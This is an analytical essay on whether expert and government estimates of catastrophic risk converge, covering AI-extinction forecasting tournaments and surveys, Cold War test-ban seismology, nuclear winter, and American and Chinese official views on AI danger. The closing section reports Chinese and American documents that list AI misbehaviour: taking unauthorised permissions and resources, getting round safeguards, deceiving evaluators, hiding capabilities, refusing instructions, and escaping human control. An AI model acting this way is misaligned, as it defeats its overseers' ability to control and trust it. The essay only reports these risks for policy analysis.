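One proposed crux was whether at least three of five well-known researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates of catastrophe by 2030. If they did, the median estimate among the concerned participants would fall to 6%. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change their estimates at all. One explained that these researchers thought very differently from him and had not convinced him so far, so a change in their views might not be a reason to change his. The question that mattered most to the skeptics was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more.

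The question about alignment researchers would increase disagreement more than any other the study tested. Most participants expected that those researchers would not change their minds. In that case, the concerned group would become somewhat more worried and the skeptics' views would not change.

A participant who thinks the other side reasons badly about the far future has a reason to discount its estimates, even after 80 hours of polite discussion. Such a dispute does not meet Cowen and Hanson's definition of honest disagreement, which requires each side to respect the other's relevant abilities. Deliberate misstatement probably does not explain the gap, because the participants had pseudonyms and little to gain from misleading each other, though some of the concerned group worked on AI safety and had professional reasons to consider it important. Aumann's theorem provides no way to determine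 which side is right about the other's reasoning.

The participants' statements about what would change their minds may also be unreliable. In the ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said that a series of increasingly deadly AI accidents would raise the risk to 37%. When the group had an hour to think about a version of the same question, its median answer was 17%, lower than its original estimate. The concerned participants also often said that particular government policies would change their estimates little, but three of them lowered their estimates because governments had begun to pay attention to AI.

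### Closer answers to broader questions

The two groups were much closer on other questions about harm from AI. At a participant's suggestion, the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, a halving of the human population, and a collapse in people's ratings of their own lives. They also asked about much longer periods.

| Outcome caused by AI | Skeptics' median | Concerned group's median | Ratio of odds |
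|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final estimates) | 0.12% | 20% | 208 |
| Death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 47 |
| Any of the wider set of bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 6.5 |
| Any of the wider set within a thousand years | 30% | 40% | 1.6 |

Most of the difference in odds disappears when the question covers less extreme outcomes, even with the same deadline. Extending the deadline removes most of the rest. The concerned group placed nearly all its probability before 2100, while the skeptics put 12% on the period from 2100 to 2200 and 20% on the eight centuries after that.

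Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. The skeptics expected some important tasks to still need people, robots to develop more slowly than software, and societies to delay or refuse to use the most powerful systems.

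The similar thousand-year figures therefore do not mean the two groups agreed about the danger to people alive today. Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting over such periods, and many participants said their estimates were very rough. But agreement on the wider set of outcomes may matter more for policy than the dispute about extinction. One skeptic thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance, since both were far too high.

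### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues found that many arguments about AI led back to more general disagreements. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and elaborate predictions usually fail, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. Each group could name weaknesses in its own approach but still preferred it.

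According to one concerned participant, skeptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned group tended to list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If each list has five independent items, each with an even chance, the first method gives extinction a probability of about 3%. The second gives survival a probability of about 3%, and so extinction about 97%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the two sides disagree about which outcome to expect when nothing in particular happens to prevent it.

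The researchers conclude that the groups started with different priors and then got little new evidence from talking. This fits the results better than the other accounts, although the split over rapid economic growth shows that participants also read some evidence differently. The study cannot rule out self-deception, because someone who trusts their own reasoning too much would look much like someone with an unusual prior. The researchers also mention training, personality and social pressure as possible causes.

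*Why They Disagree*, a study of how guests on Lex Fridman's podcast argued about AI, sorts their premises into definitions, facts, causes and moral values. It traces their disagreement over existential risk mainly to beliefs about causes. The two sides want much the same future but disagree about what powerful AI would lead to.

### People who know the arguments less well

Unlike AI experts in general, the skeptics in the 2023 study had read a great deal about AI risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) sent a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

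Field found two clusters of belief. People in one saw AI as a tool that its users could always turn off, while people in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. Respondents rated the statement that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). It scored 1.29 among safety researchers and 2.93 among academics.

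The groups were closer on practical matters than these beliefs suggest. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have thought the risks overstated and still believed that researchers should be concerned about them.

Many respondents did not know the basic ideas of the safety debate. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that safety researchers should begin by explaining their basic concepts.

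That is sensible advice, but the survey does not show that explanation would make people worry more, because those who already think the danger is remote have less reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, and with a response rate of 10%, people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

A poll at Harvard University offers some direct evidence that argument changes newcomers' estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, after a moderated conversation on the subject, 60% of attendees with little previous knowledge raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them. Those who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident. Among self-described experts, the only changes were downward.

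The study gives a likelihood ratio of 512 to 1 for the newcomers' shift, which is what nine rises and no falls would produce if rises and falls were otherwise equally likely. That suggests a small group, of about fifteen people, who had chosen to attend the event and answered just after it ended. Still, the result fits the 2023 study, because people can learn from an argument they have never considered, as Gowers expected to when he took up the subject, but learn little from hearing again one they rejected years ago.

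### Whether events did what argument did not

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's questions, and the answers show that both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

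Experts predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did, but they were further off on climate technology. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups' scores were nearly identical, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

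The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether participants who were more accurate on short-term questions gave different estimates of long-term risk. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of each long-term risk were all close to zero, so a good record did not help to show whose estimate of extinction to trust. The test was weak, though, because it used only 38 questions, many of them about slow trends or unlikely events. More forecasts can be scored in 2030.

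Forecasters have since had several more years of rapid AI progress to learn from. The institute follows their views through a series of surveys called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the series with 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

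The best evidence that events have brought some forecasts together comes from LEAP, which has asked the same people the same question twice. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly moved. The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, without any organised debate.

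Superforecasters now expect some AI developments sooner than experts do. Asked when an AI model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80% success rate, superforecasters gave a median year of 2028 and experts gave 2030. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the Olympiad in 2035, while experts expected it in 2030.

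But forecasters can come to think AI more capable without thinking it more dangerous. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics. The survey closed in September 2025, and in November 2026 AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The 2023 participants had not expected success in mathematics to change their estimates of catastrophe much. If AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, the median skeptic would raise the probability of existential catastrophe from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant would lower it from about 24% to 20%.

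Experts and superforecasters now give similar answers to some questions about harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. The public's median was 35%.

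This does not show that the dispute of 2022 is over. An accident that kills 50 people is very different from human extinction, and the 2023 study found that the two sides were always much closer on less extreme outcomes. Two people could agree exactly on the probability of such an accident and still differ by a factor of a hundred on the probability of extinction.

The same survey included a question closer to the tournament's, about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts' median estimates depended heavily on how fast AI develops before 2030.

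| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute's summary gives these medians only for experts, so it does not show whether superforecasters' estimates of the risk of a catastrophe are still several times lower.

Even the experts' figures are hard to compare with those from the 2022 tournament, when their median for a catastrophe by 2100 was 12%. Both of the new figures are lower, but experts have not necessarily become calmer, because a change in who answered or in what they were asked could produce the whole difference. The tournament's experts included researchers who specialised in existential risk, while LEAP's also include economists and many staff of policy organisations. The tournament asked for one overall estimate, whereas the new figures each assume a particular speed of progress.

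The wording of such surveys can also mislead their organisers. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected *Introducing LEAP* after readers found that it had misdescribed the answers to a question about what the panellists themselves would later judge to be true. LEAP's next wave, reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, turned to the benefits of AI. Asking the 169 people from 2022 for their estimates of extinction again, in the same words, would be a much better test of convergence.

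## Whether rival governments have converged on a technical estimate

Unlike the forecasters, the American and Soviet scientists who argued about detecting underground nuclear tests could set off explosions and measure them. In the 1980s, scientists from the two countries also tried to estimate how far the smoke from a nuclear war would cool the Earth, which they could not test directly.

### What the experts agreed in 1958

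In the 1950s the Soviet Union wanted to ban nuclear tests first and monitor the ban afterwards, while the United States wanted the monitoring system in place first. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out whether monitoring was possible. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a ban was a political matter, but he agreed to the talks, and the Conference of Experts met in Geneva in July and August 1958.

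Tests in the air or the oceans were fairly easy to detect. A deep underground test can be detected at a distance only through seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every monitoring station should first move up. In an earthquake, it first moves down at some stations. The experts relied on this difference, although background noise can easily hide the first movement. Richards and Zavales (1996) point out in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, the American Rainier test of 1957. It released as much energy as 1,700 tons of TNT, a yield of 1.7 kilotons.

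The two sides disagreed about how many stations they needed. The figures come from *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account of the conference, which the CIA later released.

| Smallest explosion the network should reliably identify | Western design | Soviet design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | About 650 stations | 100 stations |
| 5 kilotons | 160–170 stations | 130 stations |

The experts settled on a 5-kiloton threshold and the Western figure of 160 to 170 stations. This network would identify about 90% of earthquakes equivalent in strength to a 5-kiloton explosion. Soviet scientists thought it would leave about 20 such events a year unidentified, and the Americans thought about 100. Inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious events, but the experts did not settle whether a government could veto a visit.

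On some points, evidence clearly changed Soviet minds. The Soviet delegation had calculated from theory how far away instruments could detect the sound of an explosion in the air. Three Western scientists analyzed more than 200 observations of past tests overnight and showed that the real distances were much shorter. The Soviet delegates accepted their conclusions with minor changes. The Rainier data also gradually convinced them that explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes.

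The agreement on the number of stations is weaker evidence of a shared estimate. Scoville calls it a political concession, which the Soviet delegation made just before the conference closed. The Soviet scientists could still have believed that 130 stations were enough when they signed a report recommending 170.

Western delegates changed their minds too, about Soviet intentions. Many of the Americans had arrived suspecting that the Soviet Union planned to go on testing in secret, but Scoville reports that every Western representative he asked had abandoned this idea by the end. One reason he gave was that the Soviet side had pressed for a system that worked down to 1 kiloton, whereas a government planning to cheat would have welcomed a less sensitive one. But the Soviet side had also proposed only 100 stations, too few by Western calculations to identify such small explosions.

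### New data and two ways of reading them

That October, before the diplomats began to negotiate, the United States carried out more underground tests, called Hardtack II. The seismic signals were only about 60% as strong as the Rainier data had suggested, and the first movement of the ground was harder to see. American seismologists concluded that the experts' statements about 5-kiloton explosions actually applied to explosions of about 20 kilotons. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, the chief American negotiator expected the Soviet delegation to be suspicious at first but probably to accept the data.

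New American data did not bring the Soviet and American governments to agreement in the early nuclear test ban negotiations. For months Soviet diplomats refused to consider the data because the Americans had not used exactly the instruments specified in 1958. When scientists from both sides finally met to discuss it in November 1959, they disagreed about almost everything. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* uses the verbatim records of these meetings.

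The main dispute was about magnitude, which measures the strength of seismic waves on a scale where each whole step means waves ten times as large. From the same explosions, the two sides derived different formulas for the magnitude M of an explosion with a yield of Y kilotons:

American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The formulas agree at about 45 kilotons but diverge for smaller explosions. At 1 kiloton, the Soviet formula predicts waves about three and a half times as large as the American one does. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so the difference between the formulas changed how many earthquakes a monitor might mistake for a test.

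| | 1958 conference | Americans, 1959 | Soviets, 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion | | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Earthquakes a year at least that strong | 10,000 | 25,000 | 3,000 |

The formulas differed mainly because the two sides used different measurements. Soviet scientists left out the smaller explosions and the stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where the structure of the Earth weakens seismic waves. The Americans insisted on using all the data, and the mathematician John Tukey said that other statisticians would look at anyone who followed the Soviet procedure "in a very peculiar way". Each side could defend its choice, which also suited its government. The Soviet government wanted a ban quickly and needed monitoring to be easy, while many American officials doubted that a ban was wise.

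Barth found that nationality predicted every scientist's position. He found nothing in the official records to show that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments, and the Americans' instructions did not tell them to stress disagreement, so both sides may have believed what they said, although the split looks like strategic misstatement. Some evidence also suggests that the Americans were not merely arguing for the policies they preferred. Albert Latter, an opponent of a test ban, had worked out that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion, weakening its signal by a factor of up to 300. Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of arms control, joined him in presenting the theory, although it damaged the case for a ban. Soviet scientists replied that a cavity would make almost no difference, or might even strengthen the signal. Richards and Zavales report that the Soviet scientists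 eventually accepted the theory but denied that anyone had shown it would work in practice.

The meetings ended with separate American, British and Soviet statements. Each side attributed the other's figure to the other's motives, and so had no reason to learn from the figure.

### Who turned out to be right

By 1981, seismologists were using a formula for Nevada that gives a 1-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the American and Soviet figures. But at what became the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, the magnitude is about 4.45, higher than even the Soviet scientists had claimed. Both sides had been looking for a single formula, but the magnitude produced by a given explosion depends on the rock at the site.

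The United States had an early chance to learn this. In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported that the seismic waves were as strong as those from a 5-kiloton nuclear explosion in Nevada. The report was about right, but Latter rejected it because the Soviet side had given no details that would confirm it. Americans took the idea seriously only after December 1961, when their own 3-kiloton test in New Mexico produced stronger signals than a 5-kiloton test had in Nevada.

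American estimates of the number of earthquakes also fell. By 1962 better records had cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4 from 600 a year to 170. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, had told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was about zero.

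The Americans thus moved a long way towards the Soviet position because of their own research, though not all of that research favoured the Soviet case. Seismologists estimated the depth of the New Mexico explosion at about 130 kilometres, when it was about 350 metres. Under rules the Soviet Union had proposed, that error would have made the explosion count as an earthquake and ruled out an inspection.

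As the technical estimates changed, the United States reduced the number of yearly inspections it wanted on Soviet territory from about 20 to between 8 and 10. Khrushchev offered two or three. More seismology alone could not have closed this gap, because the gap also depended on how much risk of cheating the United States would accept and how much Soviet officials feared espionage. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, makes the general point that nobody can call a treaty verifiable without deciding what risk is acceptable. In 1963 the governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

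### The dispute over the size of Soviet tests

In 1974 the two governments agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Any test that large was easy to detect, so the question became how accurately each side could measure the other's yields from abroad.

The American formula came mostly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan weakens them much less, so a Soviet explosion looks larger from a distance than an American one of the same yield. A 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan has the same magnitude as one of about 470 kilotons in Nevada, by the formulas Richards and Zavales quote for the two sites. American scientists knew about the problem. In 1965 an 80-kiloton test in Alaska had looked like 300 kilotons by the Nevada formula.

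The treaty called for each side to tell the other the yields of its past tests, which would have shown how large a correction was needed. But this exchange was to follow ratification, and the United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990.

According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the scientists who advised the Air Force's monitoring service accepted in 1977 that Soviet magnitudes needed a correction. They recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. By the formulas above, a legal 150-kiloton test would still look like about 265 kilotons after half the correction. For most of the 1980s, the American government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

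A deliberately cautious figure like this may be reasonable for planning, but it is not a posterior. If one government publishes its best estimate and the other publishes a cautious figure, the numbers will differ even if both governments have drawn the same conclusion from the same evidence.

Officials also argued about random error. When American scientists measured a 150-kiloton explosion, 95% of their results should have fallen between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* reports the sceptics' view that this uncertainty made the treaty basically unverifiable. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a government could not rely on the error to hide a violation. A 300-kiloton test would have only one chance in forty of being measured at 150 kilotons or less, and an equal chance of being measured at 600 or more. If the errors were independent, two such tests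 would both escape notice only once in 1,600 attempts. But an error in correcting for the rock would affect every test in the same way.

Van der Vink and Paine wanted a complete test ban and thought its opponents were exaggerating the uncertainty. Much of the other evidence comes from the same small group of people, since van der Vink also directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Richards and the seismologist Lynn Sykes sat on its advisory panel. But there is little doubt about the geology. Evernden and Marsh (1987), at the US Geological Survey and Argonne National Laboratory, gave the same explanation for the larger Soviet signals.

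### The joint experiment of 1988

The Reagan administration wanted to replace distant seismic measurements with an American method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and engineers work out the power of the explosion from how fast the cable shortens.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* describes how American and Soviet weapons specialists met in Geneva in 1987 to help with the stalled treaty. The two sides decided to test their methods against each other in a Joint Verification Experiment. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Both governments kept the official results secret, but newspapers published these figures.

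| Explosion | American measurement | Soviet measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, August 1988 | 155–163 kilotons, with CORRTEX | 140 kilotons, from distant seismic stations |
| Kazakhstan, September 1988 | 115 kilotons, at the site | 122 kilotons, at the site |

The measurements in Kazakhstan differ by only about 6%. The Nevada result was more awkward for the United States, because its preferred method, CORRTEX, had put an American test at 163 kilotons, above the legal limit of 150. American officials said that the true yield was clearly below the limit, and they were probably right. CORRTEX was accurate to within about 30%, so the reading was consistent with any yield from 125 to 212 kilotons. The same reasoning applied to Soviet tests that had looked slightly too large.

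The experiment showed that each side could measure explosions at the other's site and get similar results. It also gave American scientists a Soviet explosion of known size to check their seismic formulas against. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, notes that an earlier formula of his, corrected for the rock, agreed with the reported yields. The two governments then completed new verification rules, and the Senate unanimously approved the treaty in September 1990.

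One explosion could not show how large the earlier ones had been, but in 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of many older tests. Sykes checked these yields with a formula that did not depend on them. The Soviet figures for two tests in 1972 were 165 and 140 kilotons, and his estimates were 154 and 138. He concluded that every Soviet test at the site from 1976 to mid-1988 was consistent with the limit, although five of his estimates were above it, the highest at 170 kilotons. He could not exclude violations of 10% or less. In early 1990 the American government stopped calling violations "likely" but still said that past evidence suggested some had occurred.

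The experiment also did not show whether anyone could police a complete ban. CORRTEX requires a hole beside the bomb, so it is useless against secret tests, and neither side's instruments could resolve a disagreement about which method to test. Some American officials saw CORRTEX's limitation as an advantage. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post at the Defense Department, wrote in 1988 that opponents of a ban hoped the time spent on irrelevant monitoring techniques would help them resist one. Yet officials stated on the day of the Kazakhstan test that the experiments had shown how effective CORRTEX was (Reagan Library, 1988).

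Disputes about smaller explosions continued. The Jamestown Foundation's *CIA Erred in Nuclear Test Allegations* reports that in 1997 the United States accused Russia of a nuclear test that the British, French and Norwegian governments thought was probably an earthquake at sea. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) quotes a 2020 American finding that Russia had carried out experiments with some nuclear yield. The two countries' agreement on how to measure large explosions did not help much with explosions near the limit of what instruments can detect.

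### Nuclear winter and the borrowed model

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that a nuclear war could start enough forest fires to darken the sky for months. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco read their study and realised that the loss of sunlight could also cause severe cold. In *Nuclear Winter* (December 1983), Turco, Toon and colleagues used models of volcanic eruptions to estimate this cooling. They found that land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25°C after a war with several thousand megatons of explosions.

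Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had already published their own climate simulation that September. It also predicted severe cooling, and many people took it as independent confirmation. But Aleksandrov and Stenchikov had adapted an outdated American climate model and used American estimates of the smoke. Aleksandrov had also worked on American supercomputers, as the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *A Scientific Thaw During the Cold War* (2016) recounts.

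In *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, a secret 1984 assessment, the CIA judged that Soviet research came almost entirely from American ideas, data and models. The agency took no position on whether the nuclear winter theory was true. Its analysts were looking for signs of propaganda, which may have made them readier to dismiss the Soviet work, but anyone could check the borrowing in the published papers.

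The Soviet simulation still had some value because it modelled winds around the globe, whereas the American study of 1983 treated the atmosphere as a single column of air. The Soviet simulation therefore tested whether severe cooling would still occur once air could move between land and sea. It did not test the amount of smoke, the most uncertain part of the calculation.

A second government's alarm about an AI system is new evidence if it comes from that government's own tests, but not if it only repeats the first government's result. People who counted the American and Soviet smoke estimates as two separate findings overlooked this difference.

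### From joint assessment to renewed dispute

The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment, an international body, then organised a joint assessment. Scientists from many countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, published it in two volumes in the mid-1980s. They concluded that the change in climate, together with the collapse of trade and farming, could put most of the world's people at risk of starvation. Later studies left this conclusion largely unchanged.

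Temperature estimates changed more. In 1986 the American climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more realistic simulation, in which heat from the oceans limited the cooling, and argued that a nuclear war would bring conditions closer to autumn than to winter. Scientists could accept this and still expect famine, because crops can fail when a summer is only a few degrees colder than usual.

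Soviet writers did not all adjust their claims. *A Soviet view of nuclear winter*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1985, held that research pointed to a unanimous conclusion and that people should plan for the worst case. In the United States the debate remained fierce for the rest of the decade, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024). Both the Soviet preference for the worst case and the Air Force advisers' preference for half a correction replaced a best estimate with a cautious figure. The caution served opposite purposes, making nuclear war look less acceptable in the Soviet case and a testing treaty look less reliable in the advisers' case.

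The scientific dispute has since revived, this time mostly among Americans. Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a review of the research, describes one set of studies in which temperatures fall within weeks and reach their lowest point two or three years after a war. Researchers at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, expect much milder effects.

They disagree mainly about how much soot would reach the stratosphere, where no rain can wash it out. For a war in which India and Pakistan used 100 relatively small weapons, the first group of researchers assumed about 5 million tonnes. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires in 2018 and found only about 0.2 million tonnes. Their critics replied that the simulation used an American suburb, which contains much less to burn than the centre of a crowded South Asian city.

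Two estimates can differ by a factor of 25 without a large disagreement at any one step. Researchers estimate the soot by multiplying the area that burns, the fuel per square metre, the share of that fuel that burns, the share of the burned fuel that becomes soot, and the share of the soot that rises high enough. If one group's figure is twice the other's at each of these five steps, its final estimate is 32 times as large.

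Congress asked for a new assessment in 2021 (Ross, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, 2025). The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) traces the consequences step by step from the explosions to the effects on society. The committee found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their smoke, and in the response of ecosystems and people. It also warned that uncertainty accumulates from step to step. Its members advised researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

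The National Academies also recommended that American agencies support projects to compare the rival models. Such projects usually give every model the same starting conditions. If two models start with the same amount of soot and still predict different cooling, they must differ in how they simulate the atmosphere. If they predict similar cooling, the dispute is about the fires. The comparison would show where the groups disagree, but resolving the disagreement would require better evidence about burning cities.

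### What moved the estimates

Exchanging estimates achieved little in either case. American and Soviet scientists repeated their formulas to each other for weeks in 1959 without coming closer to agreement. When President Carter's administration privately complained about the size of Soviet tests, the Soviet government rejected the figures. Sharing data helped more, as the overnight analysis of sound waves showed, but in 1959 the two sides had the same data and still disagreed about which measurements to trust.

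Joint measurement worked best, but the dispute over Soviet yields suited it unusually well. That dispute was largely about one number, the correction for the rock, which a single explosion of known size could do much to determine. Nobody can calibrate a model of nuclear winter this way. Sharing nuclear winter models produced agreement quickly, but partly because scientists in both countries had started from the same assumptions about smoke.

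Political interest usually came before technical agreement. The Soviet government wanted a test ban in 1958, and its delegation gave way on aircraft flights, inspections and the number of stations. The 1963 treaty followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both governments. The 1988 experiment took place while Mikhail Gorbachev was seeking wider arms agreements, and a Soviet official later told Paine that negotiators had been anxious not to offend the Americans. Some of this convergence may therefore have been bargaining, with one side accepting a figure or method it did not think was best.

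But wanting an agreement was not enough to make the estimates converge. Eisenhower and Khrushchev both apparently favoured a complete ban in 1959, when their scientists were deadlocked. Wanting one was not always necessary either, since American estimates moved towards the Soviet ones in 1961 and 1962, during some of the most dangerous years of the Cold War. Political interest seems to have mattered most when a government decided whether to let its rival's scientists near a test site. Two cases involving the same two countries cannot establish this as a rule, and testing it would require cases in which rivals measured something together even though at least one did not want an agreement.

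## American and Chinese assessments of AI danger

In the dispute over underground tests, each government stated a number that the other could challenge. As far as the public record shows, neither the American nor the Chinese government has published a probability that people will lose control of AI or that AI will cause a catastrophe. Outsiders therefore can't measure the gap between the two governments' estimates or be sure that one exists. Both governments have published many warnings, plans and remarks, but some of these carry far more authority than others.

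### What Chinese officials have published

The most detailed Chinese document is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, drafted under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and says that people should watch whether its development outruns their ability to foresee and control it. The framework also lists ways in which a model may depart from what its makers expect, including taking permissions and outside resources without authorisation, getting round safeguards, deceiving its evaluators, hiding what it can do, and refusing instructions.

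The framework says China should study common rules for catastrophic AI risks but calls innovation the first priority. It grades risks by where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent the system is, none of which is a probability.

*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, shows that the wording has become more definite each year. The 2024 version said that a future AI that acquired resources, copied itself and competed with humans for control could not be ruled out. The 2025 version added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The 2026 version describes self-improvement as already visible. The drafters' estimates may have risen, or their superiors may now let them write more plainly.

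The framework is not binding. In CCTV News' *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview on the state broadcaster, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained that regulators can still judge companies against it. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats the framework's second version as a statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers see the risks. That version is weaker evidence of what the country's top leaders believe.

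China's leaders have said less. President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". No Chinese statement carries more authority, but it is compatible with almost any estimate of the risk, even a one in ten thousand chance of losing control.

In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a more explicit assessment. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) writes in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance") that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop unexpected goals and could even threaten human survival. Eleven days later, Qiushi's website repeated the passage word for word in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

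Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. The same post notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy. The warning takes up only one sentence of the essay, after passages on faked recordings, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The essay does not call for slower development. It advises governments to begin by cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, because rival powers do not yet trust each other enough for anything harder. Without that explanation, this would seem an odd place to start for a government that thought extinction both likely and close.

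Some Chinese scientists go further than the officials. Zeng Yi, who researches AI ethics and safety, told the party's newspaper, People's Daily (人民日报, 2026), that he would rather slow down slightly and get safety right than rush ahead and risk disaster. He also doubts that training on human feedback, the usual way of shaping a model's behaviour, will work on a superintelligent system. A scientist can evidently say this in the party's newspaper, but the party's leaders may not agree with him.

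### What American officials have said

The American government's position has changed with its presidents. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The dangerous abilities listed in the order included evading human control through deception. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

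Trump's *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, is mainly about winning a race with other countries. It also acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and it recommends research on controlling AI systems. The dangers it stresses are people using AI to carry out cyberattacks or build weapons.

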